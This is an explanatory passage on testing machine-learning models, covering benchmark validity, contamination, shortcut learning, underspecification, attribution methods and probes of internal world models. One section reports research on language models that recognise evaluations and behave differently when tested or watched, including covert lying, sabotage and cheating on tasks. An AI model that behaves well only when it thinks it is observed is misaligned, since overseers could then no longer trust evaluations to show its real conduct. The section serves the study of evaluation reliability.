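Drift is harder to interpret when people act on the predictions. According to Wong and colleagues, changes in doctors' behaviour after a model is introduced are a widely recognised problem with no standard solution. A retrained model needs to be tested again.

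### Benchmarks for general-purpose models

The lender can compare its formula's predictions with recorded defaults. A general-purpose language model has no single outcome to check against, because people use it to write letters, correct programs and answer questions about loans. Developers test it on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score stands in for an ability such as reasoning, much as medical costs stood in for illness in the health-care tool. NIST warns in its outline for a standard on testing AI that high-level objectives are often difficult to measure, and that results will often show tendencies rather than definite measures.

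*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score provides evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot directly observe traits such as extraversion. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as an example. GSM8K is meant to measure mathematical reasoning in several steps. The model answers word problems, and its score is the share of final answers that exactly match the correct ones. This score can be poor evidence of reasoning ability, because a model might reason well but make arithmetic mistakes, or it might have seen the problems before.

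Bean and colleagues examined how well researchers attend to this, starting with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then kept 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one.

Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured it. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most ranked models without checking whether the differences could be due to chance, even though the check is a short calculation.

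The percentages are inexact because reviewers sometimes disagreed. When two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. But the 16.0% is probably among the more reliable figures, since it is usually clear whether an article reports an interval. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which buyers often see in product announcements.

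Another way to examine a benchmark is to compare it with others. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and ranked the models on each. The rankings should be more alike on two benchmarks for the same ability, where the order should be much the same, than on benchmarks for different abilities.

Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias, often agreed only weakly. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, agreed about as well as benchmarks for the same capability. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. A good BBQ accuracy score may therefore mostly mean that the model is good at answering questions, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial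 model.

The evidence on safety is more worrying, but weak agreement may mean either that a benchmark is bad or that two benchmarks measure different and equally legitimate kinds of bias, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence on capabilities is weaker than it seems, because if larger models are better at nearly everything, their rankings will agree across all abilities even if each benchmark measures exactly what it claims to. A buyer still can't use such scores to choose a model that is particularly good at reasoning.

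### Seen problems and faulty tests

Leakage also affects benchmarks, where it is usually called *contamination*. Language models learn from huge amounts of web text, and published benchmarks are on the web. Bean and colleagues note that models do significantly worse on newly written problems similar to those in GSM8K, probably because the originals were in their training data. Contamination can also happen without copying, when developers spend years choosing the methods that do best on one popular benchmark and so turn it into validation data.

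Scoring can go wrong too. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro test whether a model can fix faults in real software, and they score each proposed fix by running a set of tests on it. Between them, OpenAI's 2026 audits of the two benchmarks found that some of the problems had been in models' training data and that flawed tests rejected correct answers. A test might reject a correct fix because it requires a function name that isn't in the problem description.

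One of these faults raises scores and the other lowers them, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Suppose a benchmark has 500 problems, and the tests for 50 of them reject correct fixes. A model that solved every problem correctly, without knowing what the faulty tests required, would score about 90%. If a model scores 94%, it must have passed at least 20 of the faulty tests. It may have guessed the details those tests required, or it may have remembered the original fixes from its training data. A higher score near the top of such a benchmark can therefore be a sign that the benchmark is a less reliable measure of ability.

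Bean and colleagues recommend that designers keep some problems unpublished and mark the published files with a unique string of characters, which helps others detect whether a model has trained on them. They also recommend examining the answers marked wrong one by one. On SWE-bench, this could reveal that a test had rejected a correct answer.

The lender can choose a language model for its assistant with its own test instead of relying on public benchmarks. It can take 300 questions that customers asked last year, have its staff write down what a correct answer to each must contain, and keep the set private. If a model answers 90% of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86.6% to 93.4%. That is wide, but it applies to the task the lender needs done. The staff should also read the 30 wrong answers, because a wrong branch address lowers the score as much as a wrong interest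 rate.

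## Checking which rule the model has learned

A model can do well on a fair test of new cases by following a rule that its owner would immediately reject. Suppose the invented lender is comparing two simple rules. One flags applicants who missed a payment last year, and the other flags applicants from the lender's harbour branch, where many customers lost their jobs when a shipyard closed. If the rules agree on 980 of 1,000 test loans, they are both right or both wrong on each of those. Exactly one rule is right on each of the other 20, so their accuracies can differ by at most 2 percentage points.

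A test of this size can barely detect such a gap. If the missed-payment rule is right on 14 of the 20 loans where the rules disagree and the branch rule is right on the other 6, their accuracies differ by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 1.7. But if the lender expands to a region where the rules agree on only 500 of 1,000 applicants, their accuracies there can differ by up to 50 points.

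Training data, like test data, can fail to distinguish between rules. Suppose the lender's formula gets an extra input, which is 1 for the harbour branch and 0 otherwise. If this input equals the number of missed payments in every training loan, the loss depends only on the sum of the weights on these two inputs. The table shows three formulas that fit those loans equally well, with their predictions for applicants who have a debt share of 30% and one missed payment.

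| Weight on missed payments | Weight on harbour branch | Prediction, harbour branch | Prediction, any other branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.289 | 0.206 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.289 | 0.142 |

With the cut-off at 0.167, the applicant from another branch gets a loan under the last formula but not under the other two. Gradient descent does not favor any of the three. The two inputs are identical in the training data, so the slopes for their weights are identical too, and every step changes both weights by the same amount. The difference between the weights therefore stays the same throughout training. Developers usually draw a neural network's starting weights at random.

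### Identical training, different models

The general term for this problem is *underspecification*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to any training procedure that could return many different models that perform equally well on held-back data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave very differently on other data.

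Different parameter values can fit the same data but give different predictions, even if the form of the model is exactly right. For example, a standard epidemic model has two parameters, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so epidemiologists can estimate only that difference from the case counts. With invented values, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day, which doubles the number of cases about every three and a half days. Yet about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and only about 4.5% with the second. More precise early counts wouldn't help much, so epidemiologists need outside evidence, such as how long patients stay infectious.

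D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a neural network that classifies images, on the same photographs. The copies differed only in the *random seed*, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. The researchers also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, starting from the same pretrained model. They then tested all the copies on ordinary photographs and on heavily degraded versions of them.

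| Test photographs | ResNet-50, mean accuracy | Standard deviation between copies | BiT, mean accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points | 55.5% | 0.8 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points | 46.2% | 1.9 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points | 51.5% | 0.8 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points | 72.3% | 0.2 points |

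The copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on the ordinary test, but their scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated photographs. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was also little help in predicting its score on degraded ones. Even on ordinary photographs, where their accuracy was nearly equal, two copies gave different answers for 16% of the images on average.

These were the harshest versions of each kind of damage, and few people would use a classifier that is right 20% of the time. The result matters more to a developer who trains a model once, tests it on held-out data and releases it. If the developer retrains it next year with a new seed and gets the same score, the matching score is weak evidence that the new model will behave like the old one.

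### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder or different conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned to tell them apart by their position.

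The network could have passed the original test by using shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Which of these it learned depended partly on its architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have used the position shortcut.

In a medical case they describe, a network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. To see how well this can work, suppose a hypothetical test has 1,000 scans from a hospital where 40% of patients have pneumonia and 1,000 from one where 2% do. A model that only identifies the hospital gets an AUC of 0.79 on the combined test, but within either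 hospital its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

Some shortcuts come from what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure rather than from underspecification. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons draw around suspicious moles. A doctor may have marked a mole because of something the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate model on those data has to use the ink. Retraining with new seeds would produce the same shortcut, so the developer has to remove the ink or collect other photographs. With underspecification, some of the models that training could return may already use an acceptable rule, and a test that distinguishes the rules can find those models.

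### Shortcuts in foundation models

These early examples mostly involved models trained for one task with labelled data. Many developers now start from a foundation model that learned without labels for their task, so a shortcut in it can spread to every product built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for this. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people watching.)

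They trained a classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The data combined 2,597 older scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all without COVID-19, with 535 scans from a public GitHub collection. The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, averaged so that patients with and without the disease counted equally as groups. It classified every NIH scan correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub scans was only 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the GitHub patients who didn't have it.

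The GitHub scans are more varied, so they are closer to what a hospital would see. A developer who knew only the overall figure would have had no warning. Kauffmann and colleagues traced why PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID-19 scans as similar and found that much of the similarity came from text printed on the images.

The researchers found related faults in general-purpose models. CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions, relied partly on a logo in the corner when comparing pictures of garbage trucks. A classifier built on it sorted types of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers put a logo on every picture. Two models that had learned without captions did not use the logo, but when comparing pictures of fish, they attended to the people holding the fish. The researchers conclude that the training method matters as well as the data. CLIP's training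 rewards reading any text in a picture, because text often helps match the picture to its caption.

A fault of this kind can appear when the data improve. In factory inspection, a simple method that compares each product photograph with photographs of defect-free products missed 4% of defects. After the researchers switched to a better way of resizing the images, it missed 26%, because it had been relying on fine-grained noise that the new resizing removed.

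Later work has found the same problem in other kinds of models. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats it as well documented that models can score well on benchmarks by using accidental correlations instead of the intended reasoning. In robotics, *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun to study shortcuts, and proposes masking the parts of the camera image that don't matter for the task. Someone has to decide which parts matter, so masking works better against a cluttered background than against a misleading feature of the object itself.

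### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct test is to change one feature of an input and keep the rest the same. The lender can take 500 real applications, switch the branch on each, and see whether the predictions change. D'Amour and colleagues used this method on language models that score how similar two sentences are. They compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. If the model does not associate a profession with gender, the two scores should be equal.

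The researchers tested 100 versions of the model, made from five pretraining runs with 20 fine-tuning runs each. The versions' similarity scores correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between a version's gender scores and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A company could therefore choose a version that relies less on stereotypes about gender and profession, with almost no loss of accuracy.

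Changing one input can still miss a shortcut. If the lender's records also contain postcodes, a model might use the postcode as a proxy for the branch, and switching only the branch would not change its output. Switching both together would reveal the shortcut. The auditor also has to think of a feature before testing it, and nobody had suspected the metal token on the X-rays.

### Checking subgroups

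Measuring accuracy separately for each group of cases takes little work if the records show which group each case belongs to. The EDPS guidance calls for documentation of a system's accuracy across the groups that can be identified in its data. The COVID-19 classifier shows why it is also worth measuring accuracy separately for each source of data.

Small samples make it hard to tell whether copies of a model differ in accuracy for a particular group. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten copies of a skin-condition classifier by skin type. For one type, with 798 images, the copies' accuracy varied more than chance would easily explain. For another, with 437 images, chance could explain the variation. A third had only 109 images, too few to conclude much. Even though the copies came from the same training procedure, a fairness result for one doesn't automatically apply to another.

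The lender can learn most from the subgroup of applicants on whom the rival rules disagree. Its test set has only 20 of them, so it needs to find more.

### Data that separate rival rules

A developer can collect or construct cases in which the intended rule and the suspected shortcut give different answers. For example, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filtered restaurant reviews so that every favourable review in the training data mentioned the ambiance and no unfavourable one did, and set aside 4,279 reviews that break this pattern for testing. A model that judges reviews only by whether they mention ambiance would be right on all the training reviews and wrong on all the test reviews.

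The lender could collect 200 applications on which its two rules disagree. The model's predictions for these applications are enough to tell which rule it follows. The lender would have to wait two years for the outcomes only if it also wanted to find out which rule is right.

Sometimes testers have a vaguer suspicion, for instance that a model will do worse with new equipment. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera that wasn't in the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two copies were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar cameras, but their calibration differed markedly on the new one. Because the test included only 287 images from the new camera, it is better evidence that the copies differ than of how well any one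 of them would work in a clinic.

### Feature attribution

*Feature attribution* methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. The EDPS suggests considering two of them, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many small changes to an input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. For an X-ray, the resulting heatmap shows which pixels were important to the prediction, but not why. Pixels over the lungs might be important because of disease or because of the scanner's image quality. The EDPS therefore slightly overstates what a heatmap shows when it says that it helps radiologists understand the network's reasoning.

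SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. To do this, it calculates what the model would predict if some inputs were unknown, and the result depends on how the software fills them in. Suppose a model ignores the branch and predicts 0.30 for people with a missed payment and 0.10 for everyone else. Half of applicants have missed a payment, and they are the only applicants at the harbour branch, so the average prediction is 0.20. For one of these applicants, the difference to divide is 0.10. If the software fills in each unknown input independently, the missed payment gets all 0.10. If it fills them in from applicants with the same known inputs, the branch gets 0.05, because knowing the branch reveals the missed payment. An auditor who saw only the second result might wrongly conclude that the model uses the branch.

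Attribution is still useful as a first step, for forming suspicions that can then be tested. It led Kauffmann and colleagues to the text on the X-rays without their needing to know which collection each scan came from. They then tested the logo and the fish directly.

Experiments on reliability give mixed results. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), researchers planted five misleading sounds in training data, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. A method based on explanations of the classifiers' predictions clearly identified three, described the fourth too vaguely (as a continuous sound, when it was wind), and raised no false alarms. That is a good result, though planted sounds may be easier to find than accidental ones. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders,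 which try to split a network's internal activity into separate meaningful features, have shown promise when the misleading feature is simple but often fail on data unlike the training data. An attribution tool's failure to find a shortcut is therefore poor evidence that the model has none.

### When good prediction is enough

Many businesses would say that they need accurate predictions and don't care how a model makes them, and for some uses they are right. Suppose the lender wants to forecast how many customers will phone tomorrow. If the model relies on an accidental regularity that later disappears, staff will notice within a day or two, and callers will wait longer in the meantime. The lender doesn't owe anyone an explanation of the forecast, and the forecast doesn't affect how many people call.

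An unfamiliar rule isn't necessarily a bad one. Geirhos and colleagues point out that in medicine people may want a model to outperform human judgement, which could mean using features that doctors overlook. The concern is whether the rule will keep working where people intend to use it.

The argument fails for the lender's loan decisions. Defaults take up to two years to appear, so a broken rule could lead the lender to refuse or accept the wrong people for a long time. Even if the two rules agree on 98% of applicants, the decision for the other 20 in every 1,000 depends on which rule the model uses. Some of them may have paid every bill and still be refused because they applied at the harbour branch. The total accuracy hardly changes, but applicants in the EU are entitled to an explanation of an automated refusal, and a lender would not want to defend that reason.

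A learned rule also fails if using the model removes the feature that the rule depends on. The skin-cancer classifier relied on doctors marking suspicious moles in ink. If a clinic used it in place of a doctor, the photographs would not have those marks.

### Language models that recognise tests

A recent language model may have learned a rule that depends on whether it is being tested. "Follow the safety instructions" and "follow the safety instructions in anything that looks like a test" produce the same behaviour in every test that the model recognises. If it recognises all 1,000 tests, the results can't show which of the two rules it has learned, and neither can a larger test of the same kind.

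In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported on training meant to reduce covert actions such as lying and sabotage. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. These figures don't show how much of the drop would carry over to situations that the model doesn't take for a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Schoen of Apollo and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026), states that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced evaluation results.

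Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models in real use. They asked 12 models questions about these records, such as whether the conversation came from an evaluation. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest of each company's closed models did best.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results are closer to an upper limit on recognition than to a measure of recognition in an ordinary test. The results also don't show whether recognition changes behaviour.

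Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied that question at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they examined did worse in a safety test than in comparable real use. The test measured whether a model respects warnings it comes across during a long task. The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being evaluated in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

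Success seemed to depend on the purpose that a model attributed to the test. Infobae reports that models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they identified the purpose correctly in their reasoning. They succeeded 22.8% of the time when they took the test to be about resisting *prompt injection*, meaning malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads. If that were the purpose, ignoring the warning would be the right answer. Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment in which telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling them the correct or an incorrect purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The experiment is stronger evidence than the gap itself, because the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

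Other evidence on the size of the effect conflicts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. But in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that offered an easy way to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

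That was a quick experiment on a single task, and its author calls it very tentative. Its result may also fit Hsu and Arnesen's better than it first appears, because a line about measuring behaviour hints at the purpose of the test. Mentioning monitoring instead of testing has a similar effect. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that ten mostly older models followed a rule at different rates depending on whether the prompt suggested that anyone might check. The average gap ranged from about 5 to 50 points across models.

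Developers don't yet report the effect in a form buyers can use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 links awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The card gives little idea of whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made. This is a fair complaint, since Hsu and Arnesen's results show that awareness can make choices better or worse.

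A test realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next, according to Infobae's report of OpenAI's account. A model can recognize even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated replies from software tools are inconsistent. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines three methods: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that search for failures.

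The lender can do a small version of this with its customer assistant. Suppose the assistant answers 90% of 300 private test questions correctly, and staff then grade 300 real conversations from its first month and find 80% correct. The gap is 10 points, with an interval from about 4 to 16, so it is probably real. The assistant might do better on the test because it detects the test, or customers might ask harder questions than staff expected. To find out, staff can reword the 300 test questions as customers would write them, including typing errors, and send them to the live assistant among the ordinary messages.

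## Testing whether a model has an internal representation of the world

The strongest reading of the definition of a model is that the parameters hold a representation of the system that produced the data. A *world model* is an internal representation of a system's states and of how one state leads to the next. For example, a network trained on written directions would have a world model if it contained something that works like a street map. A vendor who says that a product "understands" a road network or a supply chain is in effect claiming that the product has a world model.

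The invented lender's formula has little room for a world model because it computes only one number, z, between its inputs and its output. A large network computes thousands of activations for each token, and some may represent things not mentioned in the input. Researchers study these activations to learn about the model's parameters. Activations aren't part of the model, but if the same pattern of activations represents the same thing on every input, that regularity must come from the parameters.

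### Reading a board from a network's activity

The best-known experiments use Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The colour of the disc on a square can therefore depend on many earlier moves.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. The network received only lists of moves, such as "E3", with no rules or description of the board, and learned to predict the next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this accuracy, because the error rate on test games was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game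 that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

To find out whether the network tracked the board, they used a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. The method has five steps:

1. Run many games through the network and record the 512 activations after one of its layers at each move.
2. Use the rules of Othello to work out whether each square was black, white or empty at that point.
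3. Train the probe on 80% of these records, leaving the network itself unchanged.
4. Measure the probe's errors on the other 20%.
5. Repeat the process on a copy of the network whose parameters are still random.

The last step is necessary because even an untrained network's activations contain some information about the moves, from which the probe itself can compute part of the board. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The table gives the lowest error rate across all layers.

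| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, which adds up weighted activations | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer neural network | 25.4% | 1.7% |

When a probe fails, the network may still represent the property in a form that the researcher didn't look for. Li and colleagues labelled the squares by colour and concluded that the network represents the board in a form too complicated for a linear probe. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a linear probe is right 99.6% of the time when the squares are labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead. The network's activity distinguishes the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, so the same activity means "black" on one move and "white" on the next. A linear probe can't make that switch because it only computes a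 weighted sum.

The result doesn't depend on one network design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on Othello and used an unsupervised method to recover the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

### Changing the board inside the network

Even if a probe can read a property perfectly from a network's activations, the network may not use that property. Suppose a lender's network copies the applicant's branch into one activation, but every later layer gives that activation a weight of zero. A probe could read the branch every time, even though that activation has no effect on any prediction.

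An *intervention* tests whether a model uses a representation by changing the activations and observing the output. For a game in progress, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different state, then let the network finish its calculation. If the altered position had nine legal moves, for example, they compared these with the network's nine most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

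Over 1,000 positions, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors against the altered board after the intervention, compared with 2.68 without it. For another 1,000 altered boards that could never occur in a legal game, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network couldn't have learned moves for those boards from similar games, so this is strong evidence that it computes its moves from a representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues got an equally good result with a simpler edit, adding a single vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer.

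But the network seems to use more than one method at once to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in a game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Few squares are empty by then and many of them are legal moves, so a simpler calculation may be enough. Editing the board in these late positions still changed the predictions correctly, with an average of 0.112 errors, which suggests that the network also uses the board.

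### Valid taxi routes and an impossible map

Another approach is to check whether a network's outputs are consistent with a single world, without examining its activations. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gave the origin, the destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks.

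A common test is whether the next turn a network predicts is legal, and all three networks passed it almost every time. But a network can pass such a test without tracking the state of the world. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000 discs. Choosing a column at random is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

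They therefore devised two stricter measures. *Compression* measures how often the network accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, as it should. *Distinction* measures whether it accepts different continuations after routes that lead to different places. The researchers also introduced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with the legal turn it rated least likely.

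| Training routes | Probe reads current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 10% of turns replaced | 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

The first network seems to fail on most routes that contain even one detour. Replacing 1% of turns with detours reduced its share of valid routes from 99% to 66%. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, and roughly a third of routes that long would contain at least one detour, which is close to the share that failed.

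Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. They used real streets wherever possible and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers. As a control, they inserted random mistakes into correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes alone don't explain the errors in the network's map.

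The same measures gave a different result for Li and colleagues' Othello network, which scored 0.98 for compression and nearly always made legal moves despite detours. A second network, which Li and colleagues trained on about 112,000 tournament games, scored 0.00 for compression, yet a two-layer probe could recover the board from it with an error rate of 9.4%. A fairly accurate probe therefore doesn't guarantee that a network behaves consistently, and training on a wide variety of games or routes seems to matter a great deal.

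### An accurate map that the network misreads

In the main reply to the taxi study, *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations at least 90% of the time that the taxi was there. Separate linear probes predicted which intersection a legal turn would lead to, with 89.2% accuracy at intersections left out of the probes' training.

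The researchers also showed that the network uses the taxi's position on this map. When a taxi was one move from its goal, they edited the network's activations to represent the taxi at another intersection, from which a different turn would reach the goal. In 200 test cases, the network chose the new turn 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when they used the activations for a random intersection instead. The comparison with a random intersection is important because a large enough change to the activations will disturb almost any network.

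If the map is accurate, the illegal turns must have another cause. Beckmann and colleagues trace them to *superposition*, in which a network stores more items than it has separate dimensions for, so their patterns of activity overlap. Each intersection has its own direction in the space of activations, but the average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's is only 48.1°. At that angle, activity of strength 1 for one intersection also registers as 0.67 for its neighbour (the cosine of 48.1°). On long, unusual journeys, the signal for the true position weakens and noise grows. The signal for a wrong intersection can then become the strongest, and the network makes a turn that would be legal there but is illegal at its true position.

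The map-drawing test produced many such journeys. Its origins and destinations were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the share of these rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The success rate under detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Losing track of position therefore causes some of the failures, but this correction doesn't remove them all.

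The reply's argument doesn't hold for the other two networks. Only 12.7% of intersections met the same 90% standard in the network trained on shortest routes, and 17.1% in the one trained with simulated traffic. The original study's probe accuracies of 91% and 92% are averages over examples, which can hide many intersections that the probe reads poorly. The two teams also read the activations in different ways.

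Part of the disagreement is about what a world model is. Vafa and colleagues count a map as recovered only if the network accepts exactly the routes that the streets allow. Beckmann and colleagues look for an internal structure that matches the streets and affects the turns. The random-walk network fails the first standard and largely meets the second. A passenger gets an impossible direction either way, but the difference matters to a developer, who might fix poor position-tracking by training on longer journeys.

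Changing the training objective can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks that also learn to predict their own next internal state, and reports that they learn a more consistent map from the same random walks. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two small networks of the same size, the extra objective raised the accuracy of the street probe from 81.9% to 94.8%, but raised success under detours only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

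### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A scientist might want a world model to do more than predict the kind of data it was trained on. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will go. Newton's law of gravitation explains the orbits and also applies to other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained on orbits had learned anything like Newton's law.

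They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation. They then gave the network small amounts of data for new tasks and tested how it extrapolated, a method they call an *inductive bias probe*. Unlike an ordinary probe, this method retrains the network and does not examine its activations. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should learn new tasks easily if they depend on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies.

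One task was to predict the force on each planet. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and had software search for a formula that matched its predicted forces. Under Newton's law, force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The software found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the software used predictions from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law each time.

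They ran a similar test on Othello with their own networks. If two games reach the same board, a network that uses a representation of the board should treat them alike in a new task. Their transformer scored 0.703 on this measure when first trained on Othello and 0.708 when trained only on the new task, so learning the game gave it no advantage. The networks tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same next moves.

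This is consistent with the Othello interventions, because a network may use a board to choose moves and still not rely on it when someone retrains it for another purpose. Retraining on a small data set shows which patterns a network reuses most readily, but the network may also have representations that are harder to reuse. Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the taxi network, alongside its accurate map. They argue that the grouping is useful there, because confusing two intersections with the same legal turns doesn't cause an illegal turn.

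Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the orbit network's failure partly on how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, so the network started with no information about which intervals were adjacent. After training, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from the network had an R² of only 0.86. Since the intervals cover 100 astronomical units (AU, the Earth's average distance from the Sun), this implies a typical error of about 11 AU. Unless the network stored position more accurately in some nonlinear form, it could hardly learn a law that depends on distance.

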